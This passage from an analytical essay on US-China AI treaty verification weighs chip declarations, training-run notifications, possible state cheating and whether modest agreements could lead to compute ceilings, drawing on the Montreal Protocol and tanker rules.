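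Bernauer and colleagues also cite a model by the political scientist Michael Gilligan in which breadth and depth conflict only if every member must adopt the same policy. An AI treaty could therefore give countries with few chips lighter duties than the United States and China. Setting different limits for the two leaders would be much harder, because any difference would bring back the dispute over who stays ahead.

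### Why MIRI rejects voluntary and partial declarations

Scher and colleagues object that if declaring chips were voluntary, some owners would refuse and even willing countries would distrust each other. China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips, which would give each a reason to keep a secret reserve. A limit on AI could then collapse even if both had originally declared everything.

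This is a strong argument against basing a ceiling on voluntary declarations, but a much weaker one against voluntary declarations without a ceiling, because a country that has not agreed to slow down loses little if its rival's list is incomplete. Scher and colleagues themselves want governments to share such information before a treaty takes effect, so that each has a rough idea of what the other owns.

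Tracking only new chips would avoid the search for old ones but leave too many untracked. By Plan A's figures, a government that hid 0.01 percent of today's chips would have about 28,000 H100-equivalents, enough to reach MIRI's ceiling in about ten hours.

Old chips wear out, but better algorithms could more than make up for the loss. Barnett reports estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from threefold a year, the MIRI draft's figure, to sixtyfold.

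Remote monitoring would not make up for an incomplete list of chips. Scher and colleagues note that an owner whose chips nobody can find could decline to install the software that reports on them.

### What would a suspicious government learn from notifications?

Suppose the United States and China agree to give 30 days' notice of any training run above 10^26 FLOP, stating the company, the site and the planned size. They also exchange confidential lists of their large data centers, but neither lets inspectors in. This resembles the second stage of MIRI's proposed sequence, which includes yearly reports on the most consequential systems but leaves out weights and algorithms.

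In the first year, China lists sites with a million H100-equivalents and announces three runs totaling 10^27 FLOP. American officials suspect it also carried out a secret run of the same size.

They now know which companies are training large models, so a new Chinese model is less likely to surprise them, and they know where to point their satellites. The agreement also makes other intelligence more valuable, because an intercepted message about a fourth run would show that China had broken the agreement, not just that it was training a model.

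But the notices reveal almost nothing about the secret run. At the speed assumed in the MIRI draft, the listed chips could perform about 3.2 × 10^28 operations in a year, and the three announced runs would use 3 percent of that. A secret fourth run would use another 3 percent, or less than 12 days of the chips' time. The other 94 percent could go to serving customers, small experiments or more secret training.

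American officials could not rule out several other kinds of cheating:

- The run might have taken place at a site missing from the list.
- A company might have trained one model in eleven stages, each just below the threshold.
- An announced run might have been several times larger than China said.
- A company might have deceived the Chinese government, which then passed on a false notice in good faith.

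A surprisingly capable Chinese model would be weak evidence of a secret training run. If it seemed to need ten times the compute China had announced, China might have done such a run or found a better algorithm.

A rough calculation shows how little the officials' suspicion should change. Suppose they begin the year thinking there is a 30 percent chance of a secret run, and American intelligence would detect such a run 40 percent of the time. If it finds nothing, their estimate should fall to about 20 percent. The three notices should not lower it further, because an honest government and a cheating one would send the same ones. If inspectors could cover every possible site and had a 99 percent chance of catching the run, finding nothing would lower the estimate from 30 percent to about 0.4 percent.

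Washington could tolerate a 20 percent suspicion under this agreement because it hasn't promised to hold back its own companies. If the agreement included a ceiling, the same suspicion might make Washington leave.

Notices could even speed up the race. An American president who learned that a Chinese company was about to begin a training run ten times larger than any planned in the United States might approve a larger one.

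### Can modest terms lead to stricter ones?

Many people who want strict limits support modest terms as a way to reach them. Belfield expects notices of training runs to develop into risk assessments and perhaps government approval. Each step would give officials some of the records and experience they need for the next. In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) make a similar case for the US and Chinese governments to establish regular contact before an emergency.

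Some environmental agreements have developed this way. Downs and colleagues considered the early Montreal Protocol shallow because most of the first cuts in ozone-damaging chemicals came before countries had ratified it. Its members later phased out nearly all of these chemicals. From 1954, other rules limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges remained at roughly three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments began requiring tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which reduced the need to pump out oily water. Almost all tankers complied, partly because a port could detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost the operator about $20,000 a day.

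The tanker rules worked once officials could check whether tankers had the required equipment and punish those that didn't. Belfield proposes something similar for AI, making access to advanced chips depend on compliance. That would give most countries a strong reason to accept inspections, but not the United States, which controls much of the supply, and the incentive would weaken for China as its own chip industry grew.

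A slow approach to limiting AI could fail, because governments would need more intrusive controls once a dangerous model existed. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running the finished model takes only a few.

Barnett thinks a government's refusal to accept verification can be reversed, but that better algorithms and the creation of a dangerous model are almost impossible to undo. Governments might therefore come to accept verification if given time, but the technical problem could become permanent while they wait. They also might not know when they had waited too long, because nobody can say in advance how many untracked chips are too many or what a new model will be able to do.

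Modest terms could also encourage cheating if governments saw them as a step toward a ban. Barnett warns that a country expecting a ban might stockpile chips to keep some out of monitors' reach. If treaty members announced that a voluntary register would become compulsory in three years, such a country could use that time to stockpile.

Barnett still recommends several modest terms, including location reporting on new chips, selling small buyers access to cloud computing instead of chips, and exchanging information on data centers and AI capabilities. These would help keep chips where governments could find them, but they would not slow development.

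Hotlines and shared tests would do little to keep a later ceiling possible, and notices of training runs would do only slightly more. Declaring civilian clusters and opening them to managed access would do the most, because a count of the chips would already exist if leaders later decided they wanted a ceiling. This is also the hardest of Friedman's four terms to accept, because Beijing would have to give Washington a register of its chips without getting even a limit on American AI in return.
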